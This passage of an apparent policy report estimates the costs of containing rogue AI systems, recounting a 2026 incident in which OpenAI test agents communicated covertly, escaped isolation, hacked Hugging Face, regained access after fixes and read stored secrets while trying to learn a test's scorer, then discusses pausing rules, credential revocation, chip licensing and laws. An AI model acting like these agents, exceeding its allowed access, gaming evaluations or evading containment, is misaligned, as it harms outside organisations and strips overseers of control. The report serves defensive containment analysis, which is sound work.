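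A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. In a real crisis, a delay like that could leave responders facing many more copies.

The participants thought some steps made sense regardless of who was responsible, including protecting essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they thought the government had little ability to shut such systems down and would need help from the companies that made and ran them. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems and a private channel to China in place before any crisis.

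Participants in all four meetings on RAND's scenario wanted to attack the rogue AI system once they knew it was responsible, but they didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The meetings show what informed people would ask for under pressure, but not whether those measures would work. RAND also wrote the scenario so that AI turned out to be responsible, and a real government might wait much longer for such a clear answer.

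### How dispersal changes the cost

Suppose an attack on a data center costs $1 billion, half of it for intelligence and planning that the attacker can reuse against the same owner's other sites. One large site costs $20 billion to replace, and ten smaller sites with the same combined capacity cost $22 billion in total. Suppose also that finding and destroying one isolated copy costs $1 million.

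| Target | Attacker's cost | Owner's cost to replace it | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large data center | $1 billion | $20 billion | 0.05 |
| Ten smaller data centers | $5.5 billion | $22 billion | 0.25 |
| One running copy on 16 chips | $1 million | $480,000 | 2.1 |
| One backup disk | $1 million | $100 | 10,000 |

Splitting the data center into smaller sites makes the attack more than five times as expensive, but the attacker still spends less than the holder because even the smaller sites cost billions and are hard to hide. The advantage shifts to the holder when a copy needs only a few servers, and it shifts further if those servers are rented or hijacked, since the holder then loses no hardware. Destroying backup disks costs the attacker far more than it costs the holder, unless the attacker can find many of them together.

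Global options are more expensive still, because responders also damage their own societies. If an internet shutdown cost the world $50 billion a day, ten days would cost $500 billion. Running ten thousand copies of Qwen3.6-27B, the small model in the earlier rental comparison, would cost their holder at most about $175 million a year. The shutdown would cost nearly 3,000 times as much, and many copies might still be running when the internet came back. A government might accept that price to prevent millions of deaths, but it would need good reason to think the shutdown would work.

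Dispersal would also make it hard for the rogue system's copies to train a better model together, because training requires fast connections among thousands of chips. To build a much more capable successor, the system would probably need a large data center of its own or secret access to someone else's. A government could then cut the power to that site, though the scattered copies would remain.

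## What did the containment failures of 2026 cost?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's machines attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. OpenAI could switch the agents off at any time, so it avoided the search that makes scattered copies so expensive to stop. But OpenAI still took nine days to find out that its own agents were responsible.

### The attack on Hugging Face

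The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

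Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behavior. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

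The intrusion into Hugging Face began on Saturday, July 11. Within 13 hours of first running their own code there, the agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the company's machines, taken login details for many of its services and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions in the whole campaign, which started on July 9. The agents spent about two and a half days in Hugging Face's network before the company cut them off, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

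OpenAI confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions, but METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found them.

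Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in its network. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

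### Earlier warnings

The attack followed two months of related activity inside OpenAI.

| What the agents did | Delay before detection | Who noticed | Who bore the harm | What OpenAI paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages from May 12 and reached the internet by May 26 | About two weeks | An OpenAI team | Mainly OpenAI | Nothing reported |
| Took over an internal software service from June 26 | One day for the first alert, nine for the full takeover | OpenAI's monitoring and responders | OpenAI, whose service crashed on July 4 | Cyber tests, until July 7 |
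| Attacked Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | About two and a half days at Hugging Face, nine at OpenAI | Hugging Face first | Hugging Face and users of other services | Some training for two weeks, and the largest run until August 28 |
| Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster on July 19 | None, since an alert came hours before | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI | ExploitGym, the same day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The clearest came on June 27, when on-call staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

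On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the service. They rebuilt it and closed the route they knew about, but the agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the new version came online. The leaders of the response didn't know about the agents' message board, although another OpenAI team had seen an agent using it in late May.

Stopping one run in June would have cost OpenAI very little, but a company can't stop work for every alert. If it received 1,000 alerts a year and each stoppage cost $50,000 in lost time, it would lose $50 million a year. The June alert deserved more caution than most because staff already knew the agents were communicating without permission. OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding to such alerts.

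### What it took to stop the agents

Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert on July 19. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

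OpenAI had to clean up after the agents as well as stop them. On July 20, it removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and disabled 311 software repositories they had used for messages. It also started rebuilding the compromised cluster, including its database and storage, and later removed the software service from that part of its research network.

By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked down the weights. On July 29, nine days after identifying its agents, OpenAI found and shut down one more version. OpenAI was searching its own machines with its own logs, and a responder searching other people's machines would probably take much longer.

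The agents took login details, code and data, but OpenAI's accounts neither mention nor explicitly rule out model weights leaving its machines. If none did, the incident is evidence about containing an AI system's actions, but we can learn little from it about the cost of recovering copies. Each agent depended on a model running on OpenAI's chips, and the programs the agents left on Hugging Face's machines relied on them for instructions. OpenAI could therefore end the activity from its own data centers, which it couldn't have done with a copy running on hijacked chips.

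### What OpenAI paid

OpenAI hasn't put a dollar figure on its response. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

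Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, other research and work on products for customers during the pause. The cost of the pause therefore depends on how much of the paused training's computing OpenAI could redirect. If that training normally used $10 million of computing a day and OpenAI redirected three-quarters of it, a two-week pause would waste $35 million. If the pause also delayed by two weeks a product expected to earn $100 million a month, OpenAI would receive about $47 million of revenue later than planned, and might lose some of it to competitors.

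The attack was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the attack, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help, so it would have needed stronger security even without the attack. Attributing the whole delay to the Hugging Face incident would repeat the error in Malone's figures for Estonia.

Monitoring may cost OpenAI more than the pause in the long run. After the incident, the company expanded a system that checks models' reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorized behavior. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though the share varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, monitoring would add $200 million for every $1 billion a year spent on computing for that work. Replaying a sample of answers cost $2.5 million a year in the earlier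 example of a service that size, but it wouldn't detect an agent attacking another company.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left enough time to stop them. But the company improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so the system could do worse against behavior nobody has seen before.

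The published accounts contain one estimate of the cost of investigating. METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, mainly to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. It took no payment, and its three researchers spent six days at the company. If each researcher cost $2,000 a day, their time there would have cost $36,000, less than a tenth of the value of the credits.

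The attack may have been cheaper than this one review. If 700 agents had used 100 million tokens each, they would have cost about $60,000 at the earlier AISI rate of about $85 per 100 million tokens. METR's credits alone come to nearly seven times that. But many of the agents did an unusually large amount of reasoning, and with ten times as many tokens the attack would have cost about $600,000. OpenAI supplied the computing for both the attack and the review.

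### What outsiders paid

Hugging Face had to respond before it knew who was attacking. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen login details, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models or datasets that its users download.

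After safeguards on commercial models blocked some of their analysis, Hugging Face's staff switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task they said would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen login details from leaving their network. The blocked requests probably added little to the total cost, since Hugging Face had the chips and skills to run a large model. A smaller company might have had to do more of the work by hand.

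Hugging Face has about 200 employees, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). If 50 of them spent ten working days on the response at $1,000 a day each, their time would have cost $500,000, on top of the specialists' fees. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defenses against future cyberattacks, so that figure is a poor measure of the company's losses. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he also wanted complete records of what the agents did. In early August, he described the talks with OpenAI as good but didn't say whether OpenAI had agreed to provide the computing power.

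Others bore smaller costs that may never appear in either company's accounts. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let programs use their accounts. If 100,000 users each spent ten minutes on this and valued their time at $50 an hour, the total cost would be more than $800,000. OpenAI disclosed in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026) that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read from the other two. The maker of the software service inside OpenAI had to repair flaws the agents had found.

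By these rough figures, OpenAI spent far more than Hugging Face. But OpenAI could choose which work to pause, and its spending made its later models safer to develop. Hugging Face had no say in the test and had to drop other work to deal with it.

This division of costs can make a developer too slow to stop a risky test. Suppose stopping a test costs the developer $100,000, and letting it run carries a 1% chance of an attack that would cost the developer $5 million and outsiders $10 million. Stopping the test saves the developer only $50,000 in expected losses, so a developer that considered only its own costs would let it run. But stopping saves the developer and outsiders a combined $150,000 in expected losses, which is more than the $100,000 it costs.

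Legal liability could make developers take those outside losses into account. Delangue said that Hugging Face had neither the wish nor the resources for a long court fight with a major AI developer, but others have taken legal action against OpenAI. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a suit that seeks to hold the company responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI said the suit was without merit. In November, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident* (Farrell, 2026) reported on litigation in California.

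### Longer delays elsewhere

Hugging Face discovered the attack quickly and learned who was responsible within ten days. Victims of other incidents waited much longer. On June 18, OpenAI's agents gained access to a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it. While OpenAI waited, the government couldn't investigate what the agents had reached or replace any login details they might have taken, unless it had noticed the intrusion itself.

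Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations in incidents going back to April, at least three months earlier. The company had reviewed its past tests after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that Anthropic's routine monitoring had missed the breaches, or at least hadn't made their seriousness clear. Reviewing old records is a fairly cheap way to find such cases, but it finds them too late to prevent the harm.

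Neither company's victims could have budgeted for these incidents. A long delay raises their costs because investigators have to work through months of records, some of which may no longer exist, to establish what an agent did. If reconstructing a day of activity costs $5,000, checking the two and a half days at Hugging Face would cost $12,500, while checking 84 days would cost $420,000. The longer investigation would cost less if the developer handed over a complete record of the agent's actions, which is one reason Delangue's request for records matters.

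### The missing figures

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has published audited costs. METR's review doesn't provide them either, because OpenAI's investigation and repairs were outside its scope. OpenAI also chose which dates the researchers could examine and was allowed to remove non-public information from their report. METR said the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it made some editing decisions partly to keep developers willing to invite outside investigators.

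The known incidents may be a poor sample of all containment failures. Hugging Face caught the agents itself and went public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and Anthropic found its cases only because it looked for them. Failures go unrecorded when companies don't look for them or don't disclose them. METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But these range from escapes from test environments to faked results, so most may have cost outsiders nothing. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

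It is also unclear whether an attack by AI agents costs more to deal with than an ordinary one. The security organization SANS, in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, argues that the agents used familiar methods with new speed and autonomy. If so, recovery might cost a victim about as much as it would after any other intrusion of the same size. Detection times allow only a partial comparison. Hugging Face cut the agents off in about a quarter of the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intrusion. OpenAI took 11 days, from the agents' return to the internet on July 8 to the alert on July 19. That is close to the typical time, but agents that can take over several groups of servers in half a day can do much more in 11 days than most human intruders.

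## How should a containment regime be designed?

Stopping a system on its developer's machines costs far less than recovering copies from other people's, so a containment regime should spend most of its money on measures that take effect before a copy leaves. The table lists the main measures in the order they take effect.

| Measure | Who pays | Cost in speed or service | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
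| Few storage places | Developer | Fewer points to restart from | Staff keep private copies |
| Inventory of copies | Developer | Staff must register each copy | Copies made outside approved tools don't appear |
| Weights tied to certain chips | Developer and chipmaker | Work can't move freely between machines | A thief gets the unlocked weights |
| Alarms | Developer | Extra computing | Staff stop believing them |
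| Authority to pause | Developer | Idle chips and late research | Nobody uses it |
| Revocable credentials | Developer and outside services | Legitimate programs lose access too | The agent has found other credentials |
| Notification | Developer | Staff time and embarrassment | The warning comes too late to help |
| Help from cloud companies | Cloud companies and their customers | Identity checks and mistaken closures | The copy runs on private or hijacked machines |
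| Plan for a model nobody can recall | Governments and owners of exposed systems | Hurried repairs | Some dangers have no quick repair |

### Before a copy leaves

Training creates many copies of a model. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model, so they can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy, and that existing security standards don't protect checkpoints well enough. A developer that saved a checkpoint every hour for 90 days would have 2,160 copies. If it kept only the last ten and one from each week, it would have about 23.

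The developer can't stop saving checkpoints, because hardware in these data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to NIST. But extra backups soon add little safety. If two storage sites each have an independent 1% chance of burning down in a year, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 in 10,000. A third site would reduce that already tiny risk but give thieves another place to steal from.

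An inventory records where each copy is, who can open it and when someone last checked. If registering a copy took $20 of an employee's time, all 2,160 would cost about $43,000, and software could do most of the work for less. The inventory is most useful after a break-in, when the developer has to work out which copies the intruder could have reached. It will miss any copy that staff don't register, so the developer also needs to scan its machines for large unregistered files.

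Hardware locking, which ties a model to approved chips, could protect unreleased weights too. The developer encrypts the weights, and the chips release the key only after checking that they are running approved software. NIST recommends two technologies that are steps toward this: a hardware root of trust, which is a fixed component that checks software before it runs, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while a chip works on it. But Barnett and colleagues give hardware-locked models their lowest readiness rating, which means even working prototypes are lacking.

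Some prevention costs almost nothing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its assigned test. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from the company's commercial programming tool cut that rate to less than 1% of the baseline. Such instructions protect against a developer's own agents during a test, but not against a thief, who can run the model without them.

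### When to pause

Limits on outgoing data can slow a theft, but someone still has to act on the warning. An operator should pause an activity when

p × L > C

A pause is worth its cost when the probability that the alarm reflects a real incident exceeds the cost of the pause divided by the loss it would avoid. If a pause costs $1 million and would avoid a $100 million loss, the threshold is 1%. The avoided loss includes only harm that the pause can still prevent, so if half the damage has already happened, the threshold rises to 2%.

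FAI notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment. At the rental prices given earlier, idling a data center with 160,000 chips would cost $400,000 to $640,000 an hour, so $1 million would pay for a pause of roughly two hours. Pausing one run costs far less, and the run can usually continue from its last checkpoint.

False alarms can make an otherwise good rule for pausing AI systems cost more than it saves. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 alarms a year and one is real. Pausing for all of them would cost $1 billion to avoid a $100 million loss. Now suppose staff can rule out 95% of the false alarms within half an hour and never dismiss the real one. About 51 alarms would remain, each with roughly a 2% chance of being real, and pausing for all of them would cost $51 million. If three people each earning $200 an hour checked every alarm, their time would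 add only $300,000.

Even this sensible policy produces 50 mistaken pauses for each correct one. After 20 false alarms in a row, a manager may well want to ignore the next alarm, although it is as likely to be real as the first.

A developer that counts only its own losses will also pause too rarely. If a pause costs $1 million and the developer would bear $20 million of the $100 million loss from an attack, it will pause only when the chance of a real attack is above 5%, so it would ignore an alarm with a 2% chance of being real. Its staff also have a reason to avoid pausing. Whoever orders a mistaken pause must explain the wasted $1 million, while the blame for a missed attack is shared by the people on call, their managers and whoever built the monitoring. These pressures may help explain why OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the run on June 27.

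OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff are unsure. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity, and the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI itself says, slightly less strictly, that they are "expected to pause the activity".

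If the procedure works as planned, a pause should come within about an hour of the first suspicion, compared with more than five hours on July 19. The new rule also removes some of the personal risk of pausing, because staff who pause in an uncertain case are following the rule.

Paging three teams makes a pause more likely only if each team can order one alone. Suppose each team has a 70% chance of deciding to pause during a real incident, and the teams decide independently. The chance of a pause is about 97% if any one team can order it, but about 34% if all three must agree. In practice, each team may wait for the others, so a developer should name one person who has to decide. OpenAI says its new protocol will specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

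OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company eventually wants severe problems to trigger shutdowns without a human decision. Automation would prevent people's reluctance to pause from delaying a shutdown, but every false alarm that reached the automatic stage would cause a needless one. An intruder who learned what triggered the system could also halt a rival's research by setting it off repeatedly.

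These measures only help if the monitor raises an alert, and automated monitors still miss some of the simulated attacks that developers use to test them. OpenAI's monitor partly relies on reading a model's written reasoning, which, as Fortune notes, doesn't always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. The monitor also inspects the model's internal activity and its actions.

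### Cutting off access

An agent needs passwords, keys or access tokens to do much outside its own machine, so revoking them can stop it without stopping everything else. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that it blocks the credentials the agent needs and lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account. The vendor claims that a halt order stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it.

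Revocation is this precise only if each agent has its own credentials. Before the Hugging Face attack, many of OpenAI's research runs shared a single credential for the software service that the agents later took over. Revoking it would have interrupted every legitimate run that used it. The shared credential also made it harder to tell the agents apart. In early July, OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new runs.

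Separate credentials that expire after an hour would limit both problems, but developers would have to build a system that issues them constantly, and work would stop whenever that system failed. Developers also can't revoke credentials they didn't issue. On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents found login details for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Only Hugging Face or the users could revoke those credentials, so outside services also have to be ready to act.

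Microsoft recommends that an organization have at least one containment action it can take within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without first finding the cause. This is good advice for AI systems because their behavior can take weeks to explain. After the weekend attack in July, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day. A company with 20 employees may be unable to afford this coverage and would probably have to share an outside response service.

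### After a copy is out

The first notice to a victim needs to give the times, network addresses and accounts involved, and someone to call, but it doesn't have to explain what happened. Delaying the notice spares the developer some embarrassment but lengthens the investigation that the victim has to pay for. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a victim may shut down a healthy system because of one, so the notice should also state how sure the developer is.

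Cloud companies can act where the developer has no authority, but the law would have to specify when they should act. It could reasonably require them to verify who rents large numbers of advanced chips, keep records of those rentals, answer urgent requests from developers and police, and suspend a customer when there is good evidence of an unauthorized copy. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would cover part of the first requirement.

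Identity checks are affordable if they apply only to large customers. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 2,000 rent at least 16 advanced chips. Checking those 2,000 at $500 each would cost $1 million, compared with $500 million for everyone. But these checks would miss a large order split among small accounts. To catch split orders, the company would have to look for accounts that share payment details or behave alike, which would cast suspicion on more innocent customers.

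Confidential computing hides a customer's work even from the data center's operator. This protects a developer's weights from dishonest cloud staff, but it also protects a thief who rents the same chips, because the cloud company can't look inside to check for a stolen model. The company could refuse to rent such chips to customers it hasn't verified, but this would exclude honest customers who value their privacy.

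Cloud companies would have less reason to hesitate if the law protected those that act in good faith on a verified request. Customers would then bear the cost of mistakes, so they should also have a quick way to appeal and receive some compensation, perhaps from the developer that made the request.

If recovery fails, money may be better spent on protection from the model than on more searching. In the earlier removal example, the last few copies cost $3.5 million each to find. A plan written in advance should specify when responders stop searching, who tests what the lost model can do, who warns the owners of vulnerable systems, and which defenders get access to an equally capable model. The developer has to keep its own copy for that testing, so deleting the original in a panic would be a mistake.

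Suppose a plan for repairing exposed systems after a model leaks costs $5 million to prepare and shortens the repair from 60 days to 20. If the leaked model causes $1 million of damage a day until the repair is finished, the plan saves $40 million, so it is worth preparing if the chance of a leak is above 12.5%. Such a plan works for software flaws but much less well for biological weapons, because the defenses include vaccines and protective equipment that take far longer to produce.

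### Chips that need a license

A responder's job would be easier if advanced chips ran only with valid authorization. Axios traces this idea to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that in 2024 proposed a "secure, governable" chip with an operating license.

Chip licenses could be built with digital signatures. The licensing body signs a message specifying which chip may run and for how long. The chip checks the signature, starts a counter, and stops or slows down when the time is up unless it has received a new license. To stop a copy, the body would refuse to renew the licenses of the chips running it. This would work even in a country whose police wouldn't help.

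The scheme would make copies more expensive to run by reducing the supply of usable chips, though it would do nothing about stored copies. If scarcity made unlicensed chips four times as expensive to rent, running a one-terabyte model would cost $1.4 million to $2.2 million a year, which is too much for many criminals but affordable for most states.

A chip's license doesn't identify the model running on it. A thief with a legitimate license could run stolen weights until a responder traced them, so licensing still depends on the same investigations and cloud records. Once the copy is found, licensing makes it much cheaper to switch off.

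License length also involves a trade-off. With 30-day licenses, a chip would keep running for an average of 15 days after the body decided to cut it off, compared with 12 hours for one-day licenses. But if the licensing service failed for two days, one-day licenses would stop every chip in the world, including those in hospitals and banks, while 30-day licenses would stop about 7% of them.

The chip's owner physically controls it and might try hard to defeat the lock. Designers would have to keep the owner from replacing the chip's built-in software, resetting the counter, reusing an old license or altering the circuit. They would also have to protect the licensing body's signing key, since anyone who stole it could authorize every chip. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.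 Tracking chip shipments would be easier, and Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to it.

Older, unlicensed chips would remain a problem for years. If all new chips needed licenses and the total number of chips doubled every year, the unlicensed share would fall to an eighth after three years. But the number of unlicensed chips would fall only as they wore out, and someone who wanted 10,000 could probably still find them.

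CNAS suggests that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced ones include a mechanism for switching them off remotely. If one large producer refused, buyers who wanted to avoid control would buy from it instead. Many governments would also be reluctant to depend on chips that a foreign rival could switch off in a trade dispute or a war. Whoever controlled the mechanism could misuse it at home too, for instance against a company that had criticized the government.

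Requiring several countries to approve each refusal would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response in an emergency and let one country protect a rogue project on its territory. No design seems to avoid both dangers. Licensing looks easier to defend for a few thousand large data centers than for every machine with an AI chip.

Congress is considering something much weaker. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an amendment to the bill, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. It would accept on-site audits, certifications by American companies, or signals exchanged with a trusted server. The last method works because signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server.

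The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill, which was not yet certain to pass. Location checks could help responders find chips in an emergency but wouldn't let anyone switch the chips off.

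### Standards for data centers

Most current security standards predate large AI data centers. FAI reviewed widely used standards and found that they are still useful for ordinary computing but weren't designed for AI training. For example, many were written on the assumption that the traffic worth inspecting crosses the edge of the network, but training moves enormous amounts of data between chips inside it. The standards also lack shared terms for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering, which makes it harder to write rules that require reporting them.

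FAI recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's existing catalog of controls, from which RAND adapted its SL3 list. NIST's draft SP 800-239, an early step, recommends close monitoring, human approval for critical actions and, for some high-security sites, limits on the rate of incoming and outgoing data. It also counts autonomous AI agents among the insiders who could misuse their access. The draft leaves buildings, power, suppliers and staff to a separate project, and NIST acknowledges that AI data centers lack established standards.

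The draft is voluntary for private companies but may become mandatory in practice. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements in government contracts. According to the alert, data center operators, their customers and model owners share responsibility for security under the draft, but the draft puts more emphasis on operators. If contracts have the same emphasis, cloud companies would pay first and recover the money through higher prices.

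### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the broadest binding rules on containment. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to be in this category. Providers must adequately protect these models and their physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also promise to submit a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

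The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains, so state laws matter more. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But under the law, they have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury.

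The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require some AI companies to be able to stop their models and to end or suspend users' access. It covers companies that sell access to a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would also have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown or a less severe measure. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime.

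The bill directs the department to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. These could prevent much of the disruption that Fable's users faced in June, but developers would have to build and test them in advance.

Its ordinary maximum fine of $2 million a day might not be enough to make a developer give up the revenue from a model that earns $100 million a month, or about $3.3 million a day. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, about six times that revenue, and probably would be enough.

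The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, whereas the Hugging Face attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. A court might decide that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, but Congress could remove the doubt by covering any harm to outsiders. The bill also doesn't list people stealing model weights as a covered incident.

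As of late November 2026, the bill was still in committee. A related proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Congress is divided over the FRONTIER Act. The original version would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports, but one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

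People also disagree about who should control a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy, quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, wants the companies in charge rather than the government. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Companies can act faster and know their systems better. But the pausing rule shows why they may wait too long when others bear most of the loss, so a government needs some power to overrule them. The government should have to publish its reasons afterward, because officials can also misjudge a danger.

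These laws would shift some costs from outsiders to developers, mainly the costs of securing weights, investigating incidents, keeping records and maintaining a way to shut a system down. A shutdown also imposes costs on customers, as the Fable order did. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says smaller businesses are more exposed because larger ones can afford a wider range of models.

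Victims mostly pay for their own repairs. Reports under the EU and California rules go to the authorities, who may take time to warn the people affected. FOX 13 Seattle reported that the Kill Switch Act would make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, but the penalties in the bill's July text go to the government. To recover its costs, a victim would still have to negotiate with the developer or sue.
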